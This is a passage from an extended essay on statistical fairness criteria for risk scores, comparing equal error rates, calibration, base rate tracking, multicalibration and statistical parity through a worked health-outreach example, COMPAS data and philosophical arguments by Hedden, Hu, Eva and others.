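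The outreach example shows how strong this incentive can be. To lower group B's false negative rate from 40% to 10% with its present data, the department would have to call 600 of the 800 people who score 0.1 to reach 60 of the 80 cases among them. Suppose a short questionnaire could identify 100 people among those 800 whose true risk was 0.6. The department could then reach 60 cases with 100 calls and return to one threshold for everyone. If it had to equalise false negative rates, the questionnaire would save it 500 calls.

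Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months, and they imagined a lender that broke even when 82% of its borrowers did not default. A single cutoff for everyone approved a much smaller share of the black applicants who would not default than of the white or Asian applicants who would not. The scores were also less predictive for minorities than for white people. The lender's profit depended heavily on which criterion it followed.

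| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity does, because the lender cannot use its better information about white borrowers and has to classify every group as poorly as the group it predicts worst. The lender also lends more cautiously, which makes loans slightly harder to get for borrowers who would repay, whatever their race. Because equalized odds burdens these borrowers as well as the lender, the incentive argument supports equal opportunity better than it supports equalized odds.

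The argument also assumes that the decision maker can absorb the loss and can learn to predict better. A health department with a fixed number of calls would have to take the extra calls to group B from group A, and some people in group A would go untreated. The incentive to predict better achieves nothing if nobody knows how to predict the disease more accurately.

### When disadvantage limits the evidence

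A model makes predictions about people from their recorded features. Hinsch, in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, points out that there will always be people who have the trait being predicted but lack the features that predict it. The philosopher Grant, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that this happens more often to disadvantaged people, and calls it evidentiary unfairness. For example, living in a poor neighbourhood predicts both reoffending and failure to repay a loan. A resident who would repay has the same address as neighbours who would not, and may have little other evidence to show a bank.

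*Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) describes a large body of evidence that algorithms predict bad outcomes far more often for disadvantaged groups. Grant's argument helps explain why someone can still have a grievance when such predictions are accurate. The person has the quality a lender wants, but poverty has removed the usual means of proving it.

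The right response depends on why the evidence is missing. If members of group B rarely see a doctor, their files will lack the early symptoms that would raise a score in group A, and better records would help the department find some of the 80 people it misses. In other cases the records are complete and poverty itself makes default more likely, because a poor borrower has no savings to cover a bad month. More data may then be of little use, and the lender can help good borrowers only by accepting more risk. Grant's argument is a reason to accept some, but it is hard to see why the right amount would be exactly the amount that makes error rates equal.

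### Equal care

Other arguments concern how a decision maker weighs one kind of mistake against the other. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) begins by distinguishing what to believe from what to do. A doctor who thinks it very unlikely that a bat has given a baby rabies will still recommend the injections, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. Predictive parity concerns how confident people should be, but what they should do also depends on how bad each error would be.

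Hellman thinks fairness between groups is mostly about action. For example, if an exam measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's, we cannot tell whether it is unfair to men until we know whether it tends to grade them too low or too high.

Hellman proposes a test called error ratio parity, which compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. The idea comes from the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A jury that applied this standard to white defendants but convicted black defendants whenever guilt seemed more likely than not would be discriminating. She argues that such a double standard can also appear in the balance of errors. In ProPublica's COMPAS figures, the ratio is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. In the outreach example, it is 4 for group A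 and 0.25 for group B.

Error ratio parity is weaker than equal error rates. A model that wrongly flagged 10% and missed 20% in one group, and wrongly flagged 20% and missed 40% in another, would pass the test even though both error rates were twice as high in the second group. The test is also less closely linked to the maxim than it seems, because the maxim is about numbers of people and Hellman's test compares rates. If the department had false positive and false negative rates of 25% in both groups, the ratio of rates would be 1 in each, but there would be 1.5 false positives for every missed case in group A and 4 in group B.

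Hellman treats a difference in the ratio as a sign of possible unfairness, not as its definition. She thinks it gives a decision maker extra reason to check whether the data are accurate and whether the model compounds an earlier injustice. Suppose leaving school early predicts reoffending, and black defendants left early more often because their schools were worse. A model that uses this fact treats people worse today because others treated them badly before, even if the prediction is correct. Fleisher, in *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, also regards violations of the criteria as evidence of unfairness.

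In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King use the same ratio, but they think fairness depends on how much a decision maker cares about people in one group relative to people in another, rather than on the results for each group. They draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that we feel resentment when others fail to show us goodwill. On this view, people in group B would have a grievance if the department cared less about missing them than about missing people in group A. According to the encyclopedia, they treat a difference in the error ratio as prima facie evidence of such an attitude, meaning evidence that a good explanation can overturn.

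### Models that serve a disadvantaged group worse

Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that predictions themselves can be unjust, whatever decisions follow from them. They place this view between two others. "Maximalists" want to build just societies and have little interest in abstract criteria for algorithms. "Minimalists" want engineers to concentrate on model performance and policymakers to deal with the social harms.

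In their account, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and someone could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. They are especially critical when the poor performance results from past injustice, because people who endorse such a model reinforce the structures that caused it. A lender that could learn to assess minority borrowers properly at modest cost, but does not, is clearly open to this criticism.

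This view has the advantage that it does not require making a model worse for one group merely to match another. It also depends on real social circumstances, so a thought experiment about two arbitrary groups cannot refute it.

Still, someone has to decide how to measure accuracy. In the outreach example, the department misjudges 28% of group A and 16% of group B, so the model seems to perform worse for group A. If only missed cases count, it performs worse for group B. Missed cases are surely the more relevant measure for a programme meant to reach people before they fall ill, but that judgement comes from the programme's purpose, not from the statistics.

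*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that both track crime patterns, burden groups unevenly and operate amid structural injustice, but that seem morally different. It argues that neither compounding injustice nor predictive justice can fully explain the difference.

### Does a higher false positive rate wrong anyone?

The philosopher Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher who grades papers A or B in two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. The teacher therefore mistakenly gives a B to 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in section 1, and to 4 of the 10 in section 2.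 These false positive rates, 10% and 40%, are the same as in the outreach example.

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that this mistake was four times as likely to happen to him as it would have been in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because a B there is just as likely to be wrong. Long argues that if being in the other group would not have been better in any way, the difference in rates gives Filbert no complaint of unfairness, and that if nobody has such a complaint, the difference is not unfair.

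The example leaves out why the teacher misjudges good papers more often in section 2. A teacher who read every paper the same way would normally be about equally likely to misjudge an A paper in either section. Rates of 10% and 40% therefore mean that either the good papers in section 2 are harder to recognise or the teacher is letting the section influence the grade. Filbert has a strong reason to prefer section 1 if the section influences the grade. But if his paper is just hard to recognise, changing sections would not have helped him, and Long is right.

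Loi and colleagues modify the case to make the problem easier to see. Their grader marks 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students. In both groups, two thirds of the As given are correct, and so are two thirds of the Bs. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhists who wrote A papers get an A, while 200 of the 201 Muslims who wrote A papers do. So grades can be equally reliable for both groups even when the treatment of one looks outrageous. Long could answer that the grader is needlessly inaccurate, which he also counts as a possible ground for complaint.

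Being in a particular section does not change how well someone writes or what appears in their file, whereas race and class often do. A poor borrower who would repay might well have had a longer credit history after growing up in a richer family. This borrower would gain nothing from a change of group if the file stayed the same, but has good reason to prefer the richer group if the file can change too and only the fact that they would repay is fixed. Long's premise depends on keeping the file fixed, and Grant's argument is a reason to let it change with the group.

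Long could still say that this borrower's complaint is against society, not the bank. That seems right if the bank had no way to get better evidence. It is less convincing if the bank could have got that evidence cheaply, or if the decision maker is a government that ran the bad schools.

Another of Long's arguments is harder to answer. Suppose officials used COMPAS to give cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. To equalise false positive rates, they would have to set a higher threshold for black defendants and so give money to fewer of them. Some supporters of equal error rates reply that a false positive does no harm when the flag brings a benefit, so officials should equalise false negative rates instead. But COMPAS misses 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of black ones. Equalising those rates would mean giving money to some white defendants but not to black defendants with the same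 score.

The adjustment favours white defendants because, in ProPublica's data, they have the lower base rate and the tool misses a larger share of those who reoffend. It does not take social position into account. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that a similar result in their school example is counterintuitive, but they accept it because every available criterion has counterintuitive results. People concerned mainly with disadvantage have less reason to accept it.

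Long also tries to explain why equal error rates appeal to people. If a club knows that 150 people qualify for a trip but has only 120 places, it should give each of them the same 20% chance of missing out, and it would be unfair to exclude a larger share of the men than of the women. Long thinks we apply this intuition to cases where nobody knows who qualifies and the decision maker can only act on the risk. He allows that false positive rates matter indirectly, because each mistaken detention may do more damage in a community that already suffers many of them, and this could justify a higher threshold there.

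### How risk is spread within a group

The outreach model also illustrates a statistical objection, which statisticians call the problem of infra-marginality. The department applies one threshold to accurate scores, but the false positive rates still differ because many of group A's healthy people score 0.6 and few of group B's do. A threshold shows how a decision maker treats people at the margin, where the decision could go either way, while error rates are averages that also include people far from the margin.

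Error rates can differ even between groups with equal base rates. Suppose a third group had the same 20% base rate as group B, but every member scored 0.2. Under the same rule, nobody in it would get a call, so its false positive rate would be zero and its false negative rate 100%, compared with 10% and 40% in group B.

Hellman accepts the objection, citing Corbett-Davies and Goel's *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). She notes that if the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, the ratio of errors would differ greatly from the ratio among people they had strong reasons to suspect, even if the courts applied the same standard of proof to everyone. She therefore treats the ratio only as a sign.

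The difference in ratios is a weaker sign of biased data than she suggests. Once the department knows how the scores are spread and that it has used one threshold, the difference in ratios adds no information about bias. The difference in base rates was already a reason to investigate. The error rates do show how many people that difference affects, which may help a department decide how much to spend on the investigation.

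The objection is more damaging to how Babic and Johnson King use the ratio. The department accepts the same trade-off between wasted calls and missed cases in both groups, yet the ratios differ by a factor of 16. Babic and Johnson King's account of fairness could still be right, but a decision maker's thresholds and the effort it puts into learning about each group are better evidence of how much it cares.

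Hardt and colleagues show that even complete statistics on scores, groups and outcomes are not enough to determine whether a model is unfair. They construct two situations that produce exactly the same data, and in both the best score violates equal error rates. In the first, which looks like profiling, the best score combines a relevant fact about the person, such as a driving record, with the person's group or a stand-in for it, such as the language spoken at home. In the second, the best score uses only wealth, which determines who repays and happens to differ between groups. They conclude that meeting or violating the criterion does not prove a model fair or unfair, and that someone has to investigate the particular case.

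Equal error rates therefore fail as a general definition of fairness. The most defensible versions concern errors that someone could reasonably have avoided. They include Lazar and Stone's view and the part of Grant's argument about thin records. If the questionnaire works, the department can reduce missed cases in group B to 10% without calling anyone at a lower risk than it would accept in group A. The false positive rates would still be 40% and 15%, but the unnecessary calls do little harm. If no obtainable information could separate the 80 people the model misses from the 720 who score the same and stay well, Lazar and Stone would have no ground for considering the model unjust. An auditor cannot use the error rates to distinguish these two situations and has to find out what better data would have revealed.

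## The case for calibration within groups

The outreach model misses a larger share of cases in group B than in group A, but a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of illness in both. Several philosophers think it matters more that a score means the same thing in both groups than that the error rates differ. Some go further and hold that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion that fairness might require.

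### What a score should mean

Suppose that a score of 0.6 corresponded to a 60% chance of illness in group A but only a 30% chance in group B. An official who knew this would have a reason to check people's group before deciding whom to call. Pleiss and colleagues warned that judges would have the same incentive to consider race if their risk scores were miscalibrated by race. An official who didn't know would treat a 30% risk in group B like a 60% risk in group A, in effect applying a lower threshold to group B. This would waste some effort if the decision were whom to call, but if it were whom to detain, people in group B would be locked up on weaker grounds than people in group A.

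Calibration removes both problems for an official who knows only a person's score and group, because the group then adds no information about the outcome beyond the score. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures how far a model falls short of this by subtracting one group's rate of the outcome from the other's at each score. In the COMPAS figures from Flores and colleagues, this difference is largest in the low-risk category. For forecasts of case counts, the equivalent requirement is that a 90% interval should contain the true count nine times in ten for every group of counties.

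### People, coins and rooms

The best-known argument for singling out calibration comes from Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Hedden imagines a population in which each person receives a random coin labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. People then go at random into room A or room B. A predictor uses the number on each person's coin as that person's score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5.

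Nobody could predict better than this, and the prediction does not depend on the rooms. Hedden takes it as obvious that the predictor is perfectly fair. He then fills the rooms as follows, assuming that the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels.

| | Coins | Land heads | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 12 labelled 0.75 | 9 | Heads |
| Room A | 8 labelled 0.125 | 1 | Tails |
| Room B | 10 labelled 0.6 | 6 | Heads |
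| Room B | 10 labelled 0.4 | 4 | Tails |

The base rate is 50% in each room. Hedden checks ten criteria that other researchers have proposed. Each requires some quantity to be the same in both rooms.

| Quantity | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
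| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The predictor violates all ten criteria, including predictive parity, so the argument counts against Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as well as ProPublica's criticism of it. Unequal base rates cannot explain the violations here. Most of room A's coins strongly favour one side, while all of room B's are close to even, so anyone would make more mistakes in room B.

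Calibration is the eleventh criterion on Hedden's list, and the predictor cannot violate it, because people with a 0.75 coin have a 75% chance of heads whichever room they are in. The predictor can violate the other ten. Since a requirement of fairness must hold wherever there is perfect fairness, Hedden concludes that none of those ten is a requirement. This does not rule out calibration, but the support for it comes from the argument about meaning. If a score were evidence of different things in the two rooms, using it would seem to treat people differently because of their room.

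He says that calibration is "perhaps" necessary and probably not sufficient for fairness, and that violating the other criteria can still be evidence of unfairness. He also thinks that equality of meaning supports only the weaker form of calibration, in which a given score corresponds to the same rate in each group. He treats the further requirement that a score of 0.6 correspond to a 60% rate as a matter of accuracy. A fair prediction can still lead to an unjust result, which officials may do better to correct without changing the prediction. For example, the health department could keep its scores and lower the threshold for group B.

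Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the label describes one coin, and anyone could check it by tossing that coin many times. A court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so a defendant's score comes from the records of other people. Viganò and colleagues argue that people have some right to be treated as individuals, that scores of this kind may infringe that right, and that fairness may then require an extra condition such as equal error rates.

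Hedden partly answers this with another version of the example, in which people are randomly assigned to rooms but an algorithm scores them on their real features, for instance to predict whether they will default. These scores can be based on other people's records. The ten criteria can still fail, even though nobody is worse off because of their room.

A bigger weakness is that people are assigned to the rooms at random. Race affects what is in people's records and how others treat them, and Hedden admits that room assignment affects neither. He replies that one counterexample is enough to defeat a general requirement, which is true if the requirement covers every possible division of people. But Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend theirs only for socially salient groups, so two random rooms are not a counterexample to it. They then have to explain why error rates matter for such groups in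 particular.

### Average scores that follow base rates

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking in 2022 as a rival to calibration. The coin example does not count against this criterion either, because the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, derives base rate tracking from the idea that only a proportionate difference in the relevant behaviour can justify a difference in treatment. The criterion requires that groups' average scores differ by no more than their base rates do, and by no less. Eva thinks the second requirement is just as compelling as the first. If women reoffended much less often than men, it would be unfair to predict that they reoffend at a similar rate.

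Relabelling the outreach scores shows what the criterion adds. Suppose the model reported 0.9 wherever it now reports 0.6. People with the same score would still fall ill at the same rate in both groups, so the weaker form of calibration would hold. But the average scores would be 0.58 in group A and 0.26 in group B, a gap of 32 points where the base rates differ by 20. The scores would overstate how much riskier group A is. Full calibration would rule this out too, since only 60% of the people who scored 0.9 would fall ill. Eva's criterion therefore matters most when scores are grades and not probabilities. *Reevaluating COMPAS* applies it to such a case and finds that COMPAS departs significantly from base rate tracking even though it passes the weaker form of calibration. A result like this depends on how one converts grades from 1 to 10 into numbers comparable with a rate.

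Eva also argues that calibration is not necessary for fairness. In Eva's example, which Hu (2024) reproduces in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, an algorithm scores four equally large groups of drivers on their credit history alone.

| | Score | Actual risk, young drivers | Actual risk, old drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 5% | 3.75% | 2.5% |
| Bad credit | 10% | 3.75% | 5% |

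Scores of 5% and 10% each correspond to different risks for young and old drivers. But both groups have an average score of 7.5% and an average risk of 3.75%, so base rate tracking holds, and Eva sees no unfairness to either age group.

Hu finds this hard to accept. An old driver with good credit has a lower risk than a young one with the same score, and does not benefit when old drivers with bad credit get scores below their actual risk. Credit history does not predict the risk of young drivers, yet the algorithm scores them on it. Her criticism points to a general weakness of a criterion based only on averages. The health department could give the score 0.6 to 200 people picked at random from group B and 0.1 to everyone else in the group, and base rate tracking would still hold.

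The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the other half of Eva's motivation. Airports screen every passenger's bags although passengers pose different risks, and people consider this fair because it ignores those differences. Eva could answer that screening is a decision rather than a prediction, since an airport could estimate risks accurately and still search everyone.

### One person, many groups

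Hu's main target is the claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and a score that is calibrated for one division of them is usually miscalibrated for another. In her example, an algorithm gives the score 8 to people in eight equally large groups, and the outcome occurs at these rates:

| | Men, 35 | Women, 35 | Men, 20 | Women, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
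| Black | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| White | 100% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

The outcome occurs for 80% of the black people, 80% of the white people and 80% of each age group, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the outcome occurs for 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. Emily is white, 20 and female. Her score of 8 means a risk of 80% if we consider only her race, 67.5% if we consider only her sex, and 70% if we consider her race, age and sex together. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem and have not agreed on a solution. Hu adds that a solution would make calibration unnecessary, because we could then look up each person's correct probability.

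A defender of calibration can limit the claim to groups and say that a score means the same on average for black people as for white people. Hu objects that this is little comfort to the individuals who receive the scores. Hedden is concerned with something in between, unfairness to individuals because of their group. Hu replies that an official who acts on the score alone does not treat Emily as a white person or as a woman, and that no statistic can show which of her groups explains an error in her score.

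The more modest defence is that calibration by race removes one reason to treat people differently by race, but Hu's table shows that this benefit is fragile. If a judge knows only the score and the defendant's race, race adds no information to the score. Race becomes informative again once the judge also knows the defendant's sex, and judges usually know both. The rate is 90% for black men and 95% for white men, and 70% for black women and 65% for white women. These five-point differences are much smaller than the 25 points between men and women, so calibration by race still achieves something. Hu leaves room for using it as a diagnostic.

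One might also require calibration only for the groups that matter morally, such as races and sexes. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, doubts that anyone can list these groups. Many non-discrimination rules do not mention rural people, for example, but a significant bias against them would surely matter, and a score without it would be fairer. This suggests treating calibration as a matter of degree, so that a score improves as it becomes calibrated for more ways of dividing the population.

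### A hiring committee without an algorithm

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen asks whether anybody cares about calibration outside algorithms. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs. Past discrimination kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones, among both men and women.

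| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and the committee approves them | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but the committee approves them | 32 | 48 |
| Share of approved applicants who are qualified | 84% | 27% |

Researchers who test employers for bias by sending out identical applications under male and female names would find nothing wrong with this hiring committee, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most of us would agree with them. Yet the committee's approval means something very different for men and for women. If this difference is not an unfair bias in hiring, and hiring does not differ from sentencing in this respect, then it is not an unfair bias in sentencing either.

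He considers several possible differences between the two settings and rejects them all. For example, a computer that reached the same verdict as the committee on every applicant could hardly be biased if the committee was not. He also points out that insisting on calibration has a strange consequence. If the committee gave every man a few bonus points for being male, approved men could still be more likely to be qualified than approved women, and men could then complain of bias against them.

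Because the committee gives only a yes or no, what he calls calibration is predictive parity, which Hedden had already ruled out with his coin example. But the problem returns if we convert the committee's verdicts into calibrated scores. Approved men would then score 0.84 and approved women 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the firm would hire no women, not even the 18 qualified ones the committee had correctly approved. A score that ignored sex would be 0.69 for every approved applicant and miscalibrated for both sexes.

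Hedden discusses a conflict of this kind in a footnote. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. Nobody can then give calibrated scores without considering which room a person is in. If he had to choose, Hedden would give up the rule against using group membership. In the hiring case, that means marking down approved women for being women, which most people would call discrimination. Using group membership seems much less objectionable in other cases. Castro notes in *Just Machines* that women reoffend less often than men in some settings, so a score that ignores sex overstates their risk.

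These examples support the view in Loi and Heitz's *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) that breaching calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others, and that arguments from single examples do not generalise. In a later version of his argument, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Lippert-Rasmussen considers only miscalibration that results from different base rates, and he allows that miscalibration can be a good sign of unfairness. Where calibration and blindness to group membership conflict, the best remedy is usually more information about each person. If the firm could watch all 260 approved applicants work for a week, knowing their sex would add very little.

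### Calibration by withheld information

A model can also be calibrated and nearly useless to one of the groups. Suppose the health department kept group A's scores the same but ignored everything it knew about individuals in group B and gave all 1,000 of them a score of 0.2. Since 20% of them fall ill, the score would be perfectly calibrated.

| Group B | Original scores | Everyone scores 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
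| People called at a threshold of 0.5 | 200 | 0 |
| Cases reached | 120 | 0 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 100% |
| Average score of cases minus that of non-cases | 0.25 | 0 |

An official who wanted to keep group B out of the programme could do so this way and still pass a calibration audit. The score would also satisfy base rate tracking, as Stewart and colleagues show with a similar example in which everyone receives their group's base rate. The same thing can happen without ill will. If the clinics that serve group B never record symptoms, 0.2 may be the best score anyone can give.

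This shows that calibration is not enough on its own, and Hedden never claimed that it was. An obvious addition is to require that the score separate cases from non-cases equally well in each group. The department would fail that test, but so would Hedden's fair predictor. Its average scores for heads and tails differ by 0.375 in room A and by only 0.04 in room B, because the coins in room B are harder to predict. Poor separation in one group is therefore a reason to check whether the modeller has ignored or failed to collect useful information.

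Calibration is also easy to achieve. *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* shows that ordinary machine learning often produces it without any attention to fairness. The closer a learned score comes to the best possible one, the more strongly it violates equal error rates and statistical parity. A developer who reports that a model is calibrated within groups may therefore have done nothing to make it fair. A calibrated score can still mislead if the data behind it are flawed. Castro points out that a score calibrated to arrests can overstate offending in a group that the police arrest more readily.

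### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, a technical answer to several of these problems. It requires a score to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, on every group in a very large collection. The groups may overlap, so they can include women, people over 60, women over 60 and any other group that a reasonably simple rule can pick out from the data. The paper proves that such scores exist for any collection of large groups and that computing them is feasible. The resulting model need only be slightly more complex than the rules that define the groups.

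The usual algorithm starts with any score and corrects it repeatedly. It looks for a group in which people with roughly the same score have the outcome at a rate noticeably different from that score, shifts those people's scores by the difference, and searches again. It stops when every remaining discrepancy is within the tolerance.

In the outreach example, suppose everyone in group B starts at 0.2, and the 200 people who originally scored 0.6 are exactly those with a recorded cough. If the collection includes people with a cough, the algorithm raises their scores to 0.6, because 60% of them fall ill. Only 10% of the other 800 people fall ill, so it lowers their scores from 0.2 to 0.1, which restores the group's original scores.

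The process has to end because each correction makes the score more accurate. Shifting the scores of a share q of the population by d reduces the average squared error by qd². In group B, that error falls from 0.16 to 0.128 with the first correction and to 0.12 with the second. The error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so if every correction shifts the scores of at least a share q of the population by at least d, there can be at most 1/(qd²) corrections.

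When groups overlap, the algorithm may have to return to groups that were already calibrated. In Hu's example, it would give men a score of 0.925 and women 0.675. That corrects calibration by sex but disrupts calibration by race, because the new score for men is 2.5 percentage points too high for black men and 2.5 points too low for white men. The algorithm would stop there if the tolerance were three points, but with a smaller tolerance it would continue until it had separated the eight groups.

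Hu thinks multicalibration helps only as far as it approaches a solution to the reference class problem. Emily's score of 0.675 is closer than 0.8 to the 70% rate among women like her, but adding her income or neighbourhood might change the figure again. Someone also has to choose the collection of groups, and it has to leave out small groups because they have too few outcomes to reveal an error. The corrections may use race or sex openly, which raises the same difficulty as in the hiring case. They also do not equalise error rates. In the outreach example, the error rates stay unequal because the original scores need no correction for groups A and B.

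The algorithm also depends on what the clinics record. If they had not recorded who had a cough, it would find nothing to correct, and all 1,000 people in group B would keep their score of 0.2.

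## The case for equal selection rates

Auditors can check statistical parity without outcome records, and Bargh and colleagues say this is why so many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. But being easy to check does not make equal selection rates fair. The better arguments for parity apply to particular kinds of decision, and parity can have serious drawbacks.

### The outreach example under parity

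Suppose the health department keeps its 800 calls but must divide them equally between the two groups. In group A, it calls 400 people chosen at random from the 600 who score 0.6. In group B, it calls all 200 people who score 0.6 and another 200 chosen at random from the 800 who score 0.1.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Called, fall ill | 240 | 140 |
| Called, stay well | 160 | 260 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 35% |
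| False negative rate | 40% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 27% | 33% |

Parity shrinks the gaps in error rates from 30 points to 10 and 6, which some people will count as a gain. But it also moves 200 calls from people in group A with a 60% risk to people in group B with a 10% risk. Each moved call finds half a case fewer on average, so the programme finds 380 cases instead of 480.

### When the difference in outcomes is itself unjust

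The legal scholar Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If an event happened more often to black people in the data, an accurate model will predict it more often for black people, whatever its inputs. Some advocates of racial justice therefore want adverse predictions to be equally common across races. They can accept that the recorded difference is real and still argue that it is unjust, and that an institution acting on it penalizes a group for harm it has already suffered.

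Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring example illustrates this argument. Past discrimination has left 180 of the 500 men but only 20 of the 500 women qualified. A firm that identified qualified applicants perfectly and hired them all would take 36% of the men and 4% of the women, reproducing the full effect of that discrimination. If the firm instead divided the 200 jobs equally between men and women, at least 80 of the 100 women it hired would lack the required experience. This would matter much less for a job people can learn in a fortnight than for surgery.

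For the health department, the same argument counts against parity. Suppose group A falls ill twice as often because its members live in damp, overcrowded housing. With accurate scores, three quarters of the calls go to group A, and parity would move 200 of those calls to the healthier group. Parity helps a disadvantaged group only if the model selects the group's members too rarely for something good or too often for something bad.

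Mayson rejects equalised predictions even in criminal justice, where being flagged usually leads to worse treatment. To equalise them, an algorithm has to rank people within each race instead of estimating each person's risk. Returning to human judgement would not help, because judges also predict from an unequal past. Mayson would rather change the response to risk, offering support instead of restraint where possible, and would not allow coercion based on risks that nobody can measure without racial distortion. If the response is support, people with a higher predicted risk get more help, as they do in the outreach programme. The proposal is less useful to a judge who has to decide today whether to detain someone and has no support to offer.

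### Equal claims

People have a claim to some goods whatever a model predicts about them. For instance, everyone in a town has the same claim to a seat on a citizens' panel. If there are too few seats, a lottery gives everyone the same chance and selects large groups at roughly equal rates, including groups nobody thought to list.

This supports parity as a by-product of treating individuals equally. It does not support the health department's method above, which used the scores within each group but ignored them between groups. If everyone has an equal claim to a call, the scores should not matter at all, but if people at higher risk have a stronger claim, the scores should matter between groups too.

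| Rule for 800 calls | Calls to A | Calls to B | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 600 | 200 | 480 |
| Parity, highest scores first within each group | 400 | 400 | 380 |
| Lottery among all 2,000 people | 400 | 400 | 240 |

Defending the middle row requires a reason why groups as such have equal claims. Two districts that pay equally for the programme might each insist on half the calls. A community with good reason to distrust the health service might ignore a programme that seems to overlook it. These reasons are strongest for groups that act together or share institutions. Even then, a department would have to weigh them against the 100 cases it no longer finds.

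### Two objections

One objection is that parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. Suppose the department knew exactly who would fall ill but could make only 600 calls, and parity required 300 to each group. It would miss 100 cases in group A and call 100 people in group B who were going to stay well. With 800 calls it could reach everyone who would fall ill, and parity would only send the 200 spare calls to healthy people in group B. So the objection is strongest when places are scarce or being flagged does harm.

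Hardt and colleagues think a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory, because it matches the actual outcome. Defenders of parity can reply that this assumes the outcome is the right basis for the decision. That assumption is disputable in the hiring example, since the firm could have asked who would do the job well after training. The reply does not work in the health department's case, because illness is what justifies a call.

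The other standard objection is that an organisation can meet parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. If the department picked its 400 people in group B at random, the selection rates would still be equal, but it would reach 80 of that group's cases instead of 140. Defenders can answer that parity was never meant to be sufficient. Calibration has the same weakness, since the department's scores were still calibrated when it gave everyone in group B a score of 0.2.

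It seems reasonable, then, to require the department to choose with equal care within each group, as well as to select an equal share of each. But checking how well the department chose requires outcome records, and parity is most attractive when no reliable ones exist. Without reliable records, an auditor can still compare how much information the department collects about each group and how much staff time it spends on each.

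### A gap as a reason to investigate

Unequal selection rates can also serve as a warning sign. American employment law has used them this way for decades through the four-fifths rule, part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. If an employer selects one race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of "adverse impact". A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small.

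The department's original rule called 20% of group B and 60% of group A, a ratio of one third. To reach a ratio of four fifths with 800 calls, the department would have to make 444 calls to group A and 356 to group B, and it would find about 402 cases. Using the four-fifths rule as a target would therefore lose nearly as many cases as strict parity. The ratio also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. A firm that hires 98% of male applicants and 96% of female applicants easily passes the four-fifths rule, although it rejects women at twice the rate of men.

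An employer who fails the rule has not thereby broken the law. A claim of disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

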